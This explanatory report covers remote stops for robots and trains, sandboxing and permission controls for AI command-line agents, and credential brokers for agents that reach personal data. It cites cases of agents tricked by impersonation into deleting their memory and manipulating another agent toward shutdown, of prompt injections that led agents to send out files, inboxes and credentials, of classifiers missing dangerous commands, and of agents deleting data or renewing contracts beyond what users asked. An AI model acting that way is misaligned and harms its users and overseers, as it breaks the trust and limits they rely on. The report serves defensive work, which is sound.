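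Remote disabling can also protect an owner. In 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, as Fylyppov and Lister reported for CNN in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. The thieves got the harvesters to Chechnya but could not start them because someone had locked them remotely. That account relies on one unnamed contact and does not identify who sent the command. The trade magazine Farm Equipment credited the dealer, Agrotek. Väderstad, a Swedish manufacturer whose machines were also stolen, confirmed the remote locking, according to DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022). Neither CNN nor DW quotes a reply from John Deere.

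The same power worries farmers who want to repair their own tractors. DW reports concerns that a manufacturer could disable a machine for any reason, while software makers argue that their restrictions keep hackers out. In *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland*, Zubrzycka-Wasil recounts the suspicion that a Polish manufacturer disabled trains it had built. Trains from a batch of 30 would not run after a competitor had serviced them. The competitor hired hackers, who found signs that the manufacturer had programmed the trains to fail, for example after more than ten days at a competitor's workshop. Zubrzycka-Wasil works for Poland's audit office, which did not investigate the case, and she does not present the suspicion as proven.

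### Robots that strangers could take over

In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the wireless setup of several Unitree robots, including two humanoids. Anyone within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot and use it to take over others nearby, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. The researchers' published demonstration only restarted a robot, but even a restart could make a humanoid fall.

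The researchers had contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped replying in July, so they went public. Nine days later, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. In April, it had told Axios that a backdoor in an earlier robot did not affect its newer models (*Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, 2025). The flaw made public in September was a different one, but it did affect some of those newer models.

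Olivier Laflamme has since found further flaws in Unitree's G1 humanoid, as Paganini reports in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026). An attacker could disable safety checks such as collision detection on the robot, which weighs about 41 kilograms. Laflamme showed that an attack could spread between two robots in one room, but its reach across a large fleet remains unknown. Unitree responded better this time, fixing the part of the problem in its cloud service within about two months and paying Laflamme $5,000. The flaws in the robot's own software will take longer to fix.

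Once an attacker controls a robot's software, only a stop that bypasses it, such as a button wired to the motor drives, still works.

### An agent that obeyed a display name

An AI agent that manages its own shutdown also has to know who is asking it to shut down. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to mislead agents that had email, chat accounts and command lines. One researcher changed their Discord display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the researcher and the agent had already talked, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed, and refused to cooperate.

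The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier conversation, and this time it accepted the researcher as its owner. On the researcher's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory and settings and accepted a new administrator. The paper's summary reports that the agent also complied with a shutdown, but a caption to the conversation says only that it began preparing one. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, so the case shows that the deception can work but not how often.

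Another researcher persuaded the same agent to follow rules in an online document that he could edit. He added a "security test day" on which the agent had to get other agents to shut down, and the agent sent one of them a manipulative email. A warehouse agent that could stop other agents' robots might be manipulated in the same way into stopping the fleet when nothing was wrong.

Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, but note that this works only on platforms with such IDs. They conclude that agents need real authentication, such as cryptography or several forms of identification. The identity check should run in ordinary software outside the model, where persuasive text cannot change the result.

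### A channel that can only stop

Combik told Industrial Cyber that the Polish radio-stop is easy to misuse, but that it can't change a signal, reroute a train or derail one. Restricting what a channel can do limits the harm from an intrusion.

The bin-fetching robot could have a remote-stop receiver whose only output is a contact in the same circuit as the robot's emergency stop button. The robot stops when the contact opens, and after the contact closes again, the robot still needs a reset and a separate start command from someone nearby. An intruder who took over the receiver could stop the robot, or block a remote stop by holding the contact closed, but could not start or steer the robot or disable its emergency stop button.

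Status reports can leave through a unidirectional gateway, a device that lets data out but not in. The FBI recommends one for any program that needs data from a safety instrumented system. It also recommends keeping safety systems on isolated networks, auditing the physical keys that put safety controllers into program mode, and displaying an alarm while a controller is in that mode. If a robot's safety settings can change only while a technician turns such a key, an intruder on the network can't change them.

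Installing updates in person takes time, though. If each of 100 robots needs 15 minutes, one technician needs 25 hours to update the fleet, and a known security flaw remains on the last robot until then. A warehouse could accept wireless updates for the route planner but require the key for any update that affects a stop.

### Checking who sent the command

The checksum in a safety protocol detects accidental damage to a message, but an intruder can calculate a correct checksum for a false one. A digital signature prevents this because creating one requires a secret key. A signed stop could work like this:

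1. The supervisor's device writes a command that names the robot, the action and the time, and adds a number it has never used before.
2. It calculates a signature from the command and its secret key.
3. The robot's receiver checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them.
4. The receiver rejects the command if it is more than ten seconds old or if its number has appeared before.
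5. If the command passes, the receiver stops the robot and records who sent it.

Without the time limit, an intruder could intercept a genuine stop command and send it the next day, when stopping might be dangerous. But if the robot's clock is wrong by more than ten seconds, the receiver may reject every genuine command, so the robot should report clock errors before anyone needs to stop it. Owners also have to replace keys regularly and cancel those on lost devices, because a thief with a supervisor's unlocked phone can send correctly signed commands.

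Requiring two people for a fleet-wide stop protects against a single stolen account. Suppose three supervisors are on call, each has a 90% chance of responding within a minute, and each account has a 1% chance of theft in a year. If all these chances are independent, the results are:

| Approvals needed | Genuine stop fails to go out within a minute | Thief can stop the fleet in a given year |
|---|---|---|
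| One of three | 0.1% | 2.97% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% |

The second approval makes a malicious stop about 100 times less likely, but it also makes a genuine stop 28 times more likely to come late. If all three accounts use the same login service, an intruder who controls that service can supply both approvals, which is another common-cause failure.

A rate limit avoids some of the delay. One supervisor could stop any zone of ten robots immediately and another zone every minute after that, so a supervisor acting alone would need nine minutes to stop all 100 robots in the warehouse. A second approval would stop them all immediately. The limit should not block stops altogether after several false alarms, because an intruder could then send false stops until the system rejected real ones.

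The button beside the machine should have none of these checks. People sometimes fail to press it even without a login, and a password would give them one more reason not to act. Perez describes how a man fell on an escalator at a Massachusetts station in February 2026 and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

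Logs help catch people who misuse a stop, as they did in Taiwan, and help find the fault after an accidental stop. The log should record the sender, the time, the machines affected and whether they stopped. It should be kept on a separate computer so that an intruder who takes over the robot cannot erase it. A radio signal that goes straight to the brakes may leave no trace on any computer network, which is why Bartosiewicz says security monitoring centres cannot detect a false radio-stop. A railway would need radio receivers to record the signal.

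### When a machine should obey a doubtful stop

Stopping should usually be easier than restarting because the wrong choice costs less. Suppose a machine receives a stop command that has a probability p of being genuine. Ignoring a genuine command causes harm H on average, and obeying a false one causes harm C. Obeying is the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means:

p > C / (C + H)

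The table uses illustrative values for the two harms.

| Machine | Harm of a false stop compared with ignoring a real one | Obey if the command is genuine with a probability above |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot on a level floor | One thousandth | 0.1% |
| Humanoid that may fall near people | One tenth | 9% |
| Driverless car in a fast lane | Equal | 50% |
| Pump that supplies a city's water | Ten times | 91% |

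The harms are reversed when the wheeled robot is being restarted. If restarting with someone in the way is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, nobody should restart it without being at least 99.9% sure that the area is clear. An unsigned message might therefore be enough to stop this robot but never to restart it.

The rule fails for the car and the pump because a false stop can hurt people. Stronger authentication helps, but a remote stop that puts each machine in its own safe state helps more. The car would park, and the pump would switch to conventional control. A false command would then do much less harm, so the machine could obey commands that are less likely to be genuine.

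Another option is to let a remote command block only the next start. OKDIARIO's *Norway tested a Chinese-built bus inside a mountain* reports that General Motors' OnStar service can prevent a stolen car from restarting, or slow it to idle speed while the driver can still steer and brake. Neither method stops a car abruptly in traffic. But blocking the next start doesn't stop a machine that is already moving towards someone.

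### Who should hold the remote stop

The owner should normally control the remote stop, because the owner's staff know what the machine is doing and who is near it. But they may hesitate to stop production, and there may be nobody on duty at night. If thieves have taken the machine, the owner may need the manufacturer or dealer to disable it.

A manufacturer can notice a fault that affects many customers before any one of them does, but its stop is also more dangerous than an owner's if misused. If it supplies 200 warehouses with 100 robots each, one intrusion could halt 20,000 robots instead of 100. The manufacturer may also misuse the stop itself, either for commercial reasons, as allegedly happened in the Polish case, or under pressure from a government. A reasonable compromise is to let the manufacturer block a parked machine from starting, but let only the owner stop a moving one. The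 owner should be able to cancel the block with a key stored away from the machine, because the machine may be needed in an emergency. Helsinki, for example, would reportedly use its city buses to evacuate people in a crisis.

A state can act when neither the owner nor the manufacturer will, but its orders can affect people they don't target. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its AI models. Perez recounts that the company withdrew both models from everyone because it could not sort users by nationality. It did not restore full access until 1 July. A warehouse whose planning software depended on one of the models would have needed another way to run its robots.

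That order affected models in data centres, but a lawyers' article published by Mondaq points out that a kill switch in a local device requires remote access to the device. A state that wanted its own switch in every robot would therefore have to require a link that intruders could also attack. Ordering the owner to use an existing stop avoids the need for that link, but it takes longer and depends on the owner obeying.

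The purchase contract should say who may send a stop, who can see the log and how the owner can withdraw the manufacturer's access without losing the warranty. CISA and ASD's ACSC likewise advise operators to agree on responsibilities with the makers and installers of AI systems. Before accepting the robots, the warehouse should disconnect the manufacturer's link for a shift and check that the robots still work and that every local stop still halts them.

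## Limiting what an AI agent can do from the command line

A command line is a text interface in which each line runs a program, and it can run almost any program on the computer. It therefore gives an AI agent far more capability than an intruder would get from a remote-stop receiver that can only open one contact. Developers give agents command lines so that they can do many kinds of tasks, from sorting files to testing software, but a mistaken or manipulated agent can then do an equally wide range of damage.

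### Commands inherit the user's rights

Suppose a production planner at the aluminium frame factory asks an agent to tidy her downloads folder. The model requests a command to list the files, then others to create subfolders and move the files into them. The program that runs the agent executes each command under her user account.

A command's permissions depend on the account that started it, and the operating system has no information about the task. If an agent runs under a user's account, every command it issues can read, change or delete that user's documents and stored mail. It can also open the browser's saved login sessions, which may let a program act as the user on websites where they are signed in. It can read any keys the user has saved for other computers, and if the user can log in to the server that schedules a production line, the agent probably can too.

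*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 207 described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, and 42% of those involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. One agent, asked to find a file in a project, searched the user's entire home directory, which holds all of their files. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were partly or wholly permanent. People report only what they notice, so these figures can't show how often such accidents happen.

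### Six limits, from weakest to strongest

| Limit | What enforces it | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | The model | Almost nothing | Anything the model ignores, forgets or misreads |
| Lists of commands | The program that runs the agent | Upkeep | Other commands with the same effect |
| Human approval | The user | Time and attention | Whatever the user doesn't read or understand |
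| Separate user account | The operating system | Setting up shared folders | Everything the new account can reach, usually including the internet |
| Sandbox with chosen folders and no network by default | The operating system | Some legitimate commands fail | Damage inside the chosen folders, and leaks through permitted connections |
| Separate virtual machine | The hypervisor | Memory, start-up time and harder monitoring | Damage to shared folders, and leaks through permitted connections |

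The order is approximate, since a badly configured sandbox can be weaker than a careful reviewer. The main difference is between limits that depend on a person's or an AI's judgement and limits that hold whatever the model produces. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body, recommends placing fixed limits outside the agent's reasoning.

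### Instructions and lists of commands

The planner could tell the agent to touch only the downloads folder, but nothing outside the model would enforce this. Zhong and colleagues found 38 reports in which a model ignored an instruction. In another 28, the program had dropped the instruction when shortening a long conversation to fit the model's limits. A better model may ignore fewer instructions, but it can't follow one it no longer receives. A prompt injection in a downloaded file can also override the planner's instruction. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in interim advice from August 2026, suggests repeating critical instructions during long tasks and warns against relying on prompts alone.

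The program that runs the agent can also check each command against an allowlist of permitted commands and a denylist of forbidden ones before executing it. Commands on neither list usually go to the user for approval.

Denylists miss some harmful commands because they match the text of a command, while the damage depends on its effect. Many different commands can delete the same file, and a script can delete it without the word "delete" appearing in the command. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, tested 1,709 real denylists and found that between 69% and 98.6% did not fully block what they were meant to block. Some of the people who wrote the lists had overlooked little-known commands. Others had deliberately left out versatile programs because their agents needed them for legitimate work.

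The order in which a program applies its rules can encourage such omissions. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, applies deny rules before allow rules. A rule that forbids a whole program therefore blocks its harmless uses too, and a narrower allow rule can't make an exception. A user who needs one of those uses may decide not to forbid the program.

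An allowlist is safer than a blocklist because it blocks any command its author forgot. But some programs run any code they are given, so allowing one of them allows practically everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, almost half of the tool's active command-line users had written their own allow rules for commands, and many of those rules were this broad.

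### Why people approve without reading

An approval prompt often shows the user a raw command on a single line. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that this kind of prompt was the most common and gave the least information. A command that runs a script may look routine even when the script does something the user would not approve.

Frequent prompts make this worse. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reviews earlier research showing that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

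Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so even a careful user would approve most of them, and the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans. People seem to pay more attention to a whole plan than to its individual commands, although some of those rejections probably had nothing to do with danger.

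Stronger evidence comes from a controlled test for which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. Even so, human approval is a poor last line of defence if it misses more than four-fifths of clearly dangerous commands.

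### Leaving the decision to a classifier

In the same test, an AI classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The classifier is part of "auto mode", in which Claude Code checks actions itself instead of asking the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

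A person adds little as a second check here. The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so the testers and classifier together would have caught 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

The classifier falls short of even the lowest reliability level for machine safety functions, SIL 1. A SIL 1 function may fail at most 10% of the times it is needed, and the classifier missed 11%. In an earlier test by Anthropic, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves.

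Anthropic sells the product, so outside tests matter, but Anthropic commissioned some of them. Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so this result mostly reflects the models' own resistance.

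*Ajar* (2026), an academic test of several defences, found that when the instruction to take an action came from the user's own message, auto mode allowed every action the researchers presented. This is partly intentional, since the user is supposed to be in charge, but it gives little protection to a user tricked into pasting a harmful request.

Letting users write their own rules in advance may not help either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants set one rule for each type of consequence before supervising a simulated day of agent actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rules set by the study's 113 participants blocked less overreach than approving each action or automated review did. People explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked. Rules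 could return the decision to the user, so they did not remove the approval prompt or its problems.

### Accounts, sandboxes and virtual machines

The factory could give the agent its own user account. The operating system would then block any command to open the planner's mail, however the agent worded it. The planner would have to put her downloads in a folder that both accounts can use.

Giving an agent a separate account helps only if the account's permissions are narrow. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with agencies from four other countries, describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and can write almost anywhere on company computers. An employee without administrator rights asks it to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. Anyone who can instruct such an agent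 effectively gains its permissions. If the agent's account had been allowed to change only the software it had to patch, the operating system would have blocked the deletion.

A sandbox can give each task less access than the account has. For the planner's request, it would give commands read and write access to the downloads folder, but no access to other personal files or the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. An agent that reads a saved key can send it to a stranger if the network is open, and an agent with unrestricted file access can change the system so that its later commands run outside the sandbox.

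Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, but the announcement gives no sample size or method. The figure measures interruptions and doesn't show how much damage was prevented. If other users saw the same reduction, someone who used to get 100 prompts a day would get 16, well below the number at which Anthropic's testers became least attentive. But the testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so most of the protection has to come from the sandbox.

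Sandboxes also block legitimate work, because test programs and software installers often need files outside the sandbox. Many agents then offer to rerun the failed command without the sandbox, which brings back the approval prompt when the user mainly wants the command to work. Zhong and colleagues found that these repeated offers push users to switch the sandbox off entirely.

Users should check which of an agent's tools a sandbox restricts. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts command-line programs but not the agent's own file tools, which run directly on the computer. Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine restricts those tools too. The settings that define the limits also need protection from the agent. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which agents can read files freely and edit the user's project.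 They must ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory, because such a write could change their own permissions.

A virtual machine has its own operating system, so an agent that gains full control inside it still has to break through the hypervisor to reach the rest of the computer. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes this design for Cowork, an agent for office workers, who may not be able to judge a command. At first, Cowork stopped working when the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the program that runs the agent outside the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside. Customers' security software also couldn't monitor activity in the virtual machine.

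Neither a sandbox nor a virtual machine protects the folders it shares with the agent, and any permitted connection can carry data out. Anthropic describes a case in which planted instructions got Cowork to send a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account, over a connection to Anthropic that Cowork needed in order to work. Anthropic then restricted that connection to the user's own session. The isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face in July 2026. The NCSC therefore recommends several layers of isolation, and for the riskiest work a computer with no outside connection and a model that runs locally. Running the model locally also avoids sending the files the agent reads to an outside company that hosts the model.

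Strong access limits can stop harmful actions that an agent's judgement fails to prevent. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a harmful request that looked like ordinary work. The agent sent out the colleague's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outgoing connections would have prevented this, because the request came from the legitimate user.

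### Three accidents and the limits that would have prevented them

On many computers, the character "~" stands for the user's home directory. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent with all of the user's rights that tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the home directory instead. Develeap's *Claude Code Sandboxing*, a vendor's blog post and so a weaker source, retells a similar case. A developer who had asked for help organizing an old project lost documents, downloads and saved passwords after approving a cleanup command that ended in the same character. A sandbox that allowed changes only in the project folder would have prevented both losses.

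That sandbox would not have helped a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, because the files the agent deleted were all inside the folder where it was supposed to work. The user had switched off Cursor's deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Cowork offers a folder that the agent can write to but not delete from. This would have kept the files in place but might not have kept their contents, because an agent can overwrite a file with nothing. Overwriting was slightly more common than deletion in the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied.

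The proposed file system YoloFS stores an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent what each command did and lets the agent undo mistakes. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. In 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS and needed less attention from the user. Undoing changes can't reverse a data leak, so YoloFS prompts the user for permission before an agent reads a sensitive file.

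Someone at Anthropic asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a program's code. The agent deleted branches on a shared server, although the person may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The company's log of such incidents also includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and one that tried to restructure a live database. These agents could use their users' access to other systems, so restricting which local files they could change would not have protected the branches or the database. Blocking the agents' connections to those systems would have protected them, as would giving the agents server accounts without permission to delete.

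### A few checked commands for a machine

Suppose the frame factory wants an agent to find out why the line slows down every afternoon. An engineer could give it a command line on a computer in the control network, which connects the machines. But many industrial controllers, especially older ones, accept commands without a password from any computer that can reach them, so the agent could change a machine's speed as easily as read it. Even a search for connected devices can be dangerous, because some older controllers freeze when they receive unexpected messages. A sandbox doesn't prevent either problem if it has to leave the connection to the controllers open.

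An agent that only reads production data doesn't need a connection to the control network. A unidirectional gateway can copy the data to a database outside that network, and the agent can study the copy from inside a sandbox, where no command it runs can reach a motor. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organizations never to give agents broad access to critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data.

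If the factory later wants the agent to adjust the line, it can add a small program that accepts only a few commands.

| Command | What the program accepts |
|---|---|
| Read status | Cell A, B or C, from the copied data |
| Set the conveyor speed | 0.10 to 0.40 metres per second, in steps of at most 0.05, no more than once a minute |
| Hold a cell | Cell A, B or C, after its current cycle |

The program runs on its own computer between the agent and the control network. A request to change the speed passes through these steps:

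1. The agent sends the name of the command and a number.
2. The program rejects the request if the command is not one of the three.
3. It checks the number against the range, the current speed and the time of the last change.
4. It checks that the line is running normally and that no operator has taken over.
5. It sends the new speed to the conveyor's controller in a fixed format, records the request and reports the result to the agent.

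A program that contains only the permitted commands works better than a denylist because it has no code for anything else. For example, the agent can't restart a cell after a hold because no command does that. An operator has to restart it.

The limits on step size and timing matter as much as the range. If only the range were limited, an agent could switch the conveyor every second between 0.10 and 0.40 metres per second, wearing out the drive even though each request passed the range check. With the step and timing limits, going from 0.20 to 0.40 takes four requests and at least three minutes, which gives an operator time to notice parts piling up.

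The program should reject a value outside the range rather than replace it with the nearest permitted one. If the agent confuses centimetres with metres and asks for a speed of 40, replacing this with 0.40 could double the conveyor's speed and hide the mistake. For the same reason, the program should reject a missing or unreadable number rather than use a default value.

A permitted speed can still be wrong, for example when a worker has just reached over the conveyor. The checks therefore don't replace the safety controller, the gates or the emergency stop buttons.

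A narrow interface is less convenient than a command line because each new task may require an engineer to write and test another command. A busy engineer may be tempted to add a command that writes any value to any controller, which would restore most of the access the interface had removed. If engineers need the agent's help with the controllers' own software, the agent can write a new version and test it against a simulator in its sandbox. An engineer can then review the changes and install them at the machine.

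## Limiting an agent's credentials and its access to personal data

The three-command program between the agent and the conveyor limits only the requests that pass through it. If the agent can also read the password for the conveyor's controller, it can log in directly and set any speed. Anyone who copies that password can do the same from another building. An operator therefore has to control which credentials an agent can use as well as which commands it can issue.

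Credentials also determine which personal data an agent can read. For example, a household robot might tidy up, answer the door and keep track of the family's day. Its AI agent can open the camera footage, read the calendar and send messages.

### What the holder of a credential can do

Unlike a harmful command, which takes effect once, a stolen credential keeps working from any computer that can reach the service until it expires or somebody revokes it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes this weakness in API keys, which are fixed passwords that one program uses to call another. Anyone who has the key can use it, so the service can't distinguish the intended agent from a thief, or from the same agent acting on planted instructions.

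Logs record which account was used, but not who used it. If the robot's agent logs in as the owner, and the log shows that the owner's account opened the bedroom footage at 3 a.m., it could have been the owner, the agent or an intruder.

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, extracted the token that proved he owned his DJI Romo robot vacuum so that he could steer it with a game controller. DJI's servers accepted that token for nearly 7,000 robots in 24 countries, and he found that he could watch their live camera feeds. DJI has since issued a fix, according to the OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026). The servers apparently checked that the token was genuine but not which robot it belonged to, and limits on what a token covers work only if the service enforces them. Making the token expire sooner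 would have helped little, since minutes were enough to look through a camera.

### The confused deputy

An agent's credential can also cause harm even if no one else obtains it. A confused deputy is a program with broad rights that someone gets to use those rights on their behalf. Suppose a visitor at the front door asks the household robot who came by yesterday, and the robot shows the footage. The visitor has no right to see it, but the video service releases it because it checks only the robot's rights.

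*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies published on 1 May 2026, describes a hypothetical company that lets an agent handle purchasing and, for convenience, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An intruder takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses it to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. This agent is a confused deputy, a program that is led to use its authority for someone who lacks it, and so is the agent in the same guidance that deleted firewall logs for an employee without administrator rights.

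In *AgentCap*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) build on a remedy they trace to a 1988 paper by Hardy. The system gives the program a separate, unforgeable permission for each task instead of a standing set of rights.

### A safer request, step by step

A credential broker is a program that controls access to other services and decides, request by request, what an agent gets. Suppose the owner tells the robot, "Send me the clip of this morning's parcel delivery." With a broker, the request could go like this:

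1. The program that runs the agent records what the owner asked for. The model cannot edit this record.
2. The agent asks the broker for the hallway footage from 9:00 to 10:00. It proves its identity with a key that no other agent or person uses.
3. The broker checks that the task needs this footage, that the owner may see it, and that the household's policy lets the agent open it. The policy might rule out the bedrooms, for example.
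4. The broker issues a token that lets this agent read that hour of footage once, within the next 15 minutes. Alternatively, it fetches the clip itself and hands over only the clip, so the agent never sees a key or token.
5. If the agent has a token, the video service checks its signature, expiry time and scope before releasing the clip.
6. The broker logs the owner, the agent, the task and the result.

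If an agent has its own identity, logs can distinguish its actions from its user's. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes one token that identifies the agent and another, signed by the user, that specifies what the agent may do for that user and until when. An investigator can then see, for example, that the agent opened video footage and that the user had asked it to.

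Checking the user's rights as well as the agent's solves the problem of the visitor at the door, provided that the robot can tell the visitor from the owner. It is harder to check whether an action is part of the agent's task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice-processing agent that notices a subscription it needs is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but nobody asked it to sign a new contract. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao list the permitted purposes for each permission and have the model state which one applies. This stops the agent from reusing a token for another purpose, but the model can still state a false one. The broker should therefore compare the request with the program's own record of what the owner said.

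A broker can also tie a token to the agent that requested it, so a thief on another computer can't use it. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built such a broker and attacked it. A stolen token worked only if the attacker could also present the agent's identity. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes storing identity keys in hardware so that nobody can copy them.

An agent can use a service without seeing the key to it if a vault holds the key. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a test of one commercial vault, run in the testers' own account, in which the agent named the service it wanted and completed the call without holding a reusable key. This keeps the agent from leaking the key, but the agent can still ask the vault to use it for something harmful.

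Dantuluri and Sundi also simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker took over a helper agent in a system with 8,100 possible actions. With one shared key, the hijacked agent could perform all of them. With the broker, it could perform only the actions its assigned task required, an average of 1.5. That average depends on how small the tasks were, but the number of actions an agent can perform no longer grows with the size of the system. They also found that three widely used frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, provide no such limits unless the developer adds them. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells a related product.

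An intruder who takes over a broker may get access to everything the broker controls. When a broker fails, every agent that depends on it loses access, so a robot that is carrying something at that moment needs an approved way to end its task without the broker.

### How long a stolen token works

A credential stolen at a random moment in its lifetime has, on average, half that lifetime left. A thief could therefore use a 90-day key for an average of 45 days and a 15-minute token for 7.5 minutes, which is 1/8,640 as long.

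The advantage of short-lived credentials is even greater when credentials leak through old logs and backups. A 15-minute token found a day after it was issued has already expired, while a 90-day key of the same age has 89 days left.

An intruder can copy many records in 7.5 minutes, so the token also has to give access to as few records as possible. A short token lifetime helps little while an intruder still controls the agent's computer, because the intruder can take each new token as it arrives.

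Short-lived tokens also make the agent constantly dependent on the broker. An agent that runs around the clock needs 96 fifteen-minute tokens a day for each service, and if the broker is down for more than 15 minutes, all of the agent's tokens expire.

### Why a revoked token may still work

Many services check a token without contacting its issuer, by verifying the token's digital signature, as with a signed stop command. This is fast and works even when the issuer is offline. But the signature stays valid after the owner cancels the token, so the service can't detect the cancellation.

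A service that checks with the issuer on every request can reject a revoked token at once, but it stops working whenever the issuer does. A service that downloads a list of revoked tokens every minute accepts a revoked token for at most about a minute. If a service relies on expiry alone, a 15-minute token that the owner revokes at a random moment works for another 7.5 minutes on average. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's gateway checks for revocation before each call. In their banking example, a token for a transfer also lasts only 30 seconds and permits one transfer.

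Cancelling a token may also leave other access in place. A service may have exchanged the token for a longer login session, or the agent may have passed some of its permissions to helper agents. OpenAI warns that existing tokens and sessions can remain valid after a broker stops issuing tokens. When a token is revoked, Dantuluri and Sundi's broker also cancels every token derived from it. Other services check an agent's permissions only when the agent starts, and the May 2026 guidance warns that an intruder can exploit the result of that check once it is outdated.

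### What the six agencies recommend

The guidance comes from ASD's ACSC, which is the directorate's cyber security centre, two American agencies, and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. On privileges, they advise organizations to:

- give each agent its own identity and keys, and refuse any agent or key that is missing from a register of approved ones
- issue credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them, and let them expire when the job is done
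- check identity and permission at every request
- prevent agents from changing their own privileges
- hold any request to delete logs until a person has approved it

The guidance doesn't specify how many minutes or hours a credential should last, and it includes no measurements of how much these steps help. The agencies' general rule is that agents should handle no sensitive data, so under it a household robot's agent should have no access to bedroom footage, however good its broker is.

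In its interim advice, the NCSC recommends that organizations include API keys and open login sessions when they estimate how much damage an agent could do, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

### How private data gets out

An agent can leak data even if nobody steals a credential. In an example from *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has sent by email. To complete it, the agent must summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service. One of those emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent forwards the inbox, then posts the summary as planned, so the user notices nothing wrong. Telling the agent to ignore instructions in emails would not work here, because the task itself arrived in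 one.

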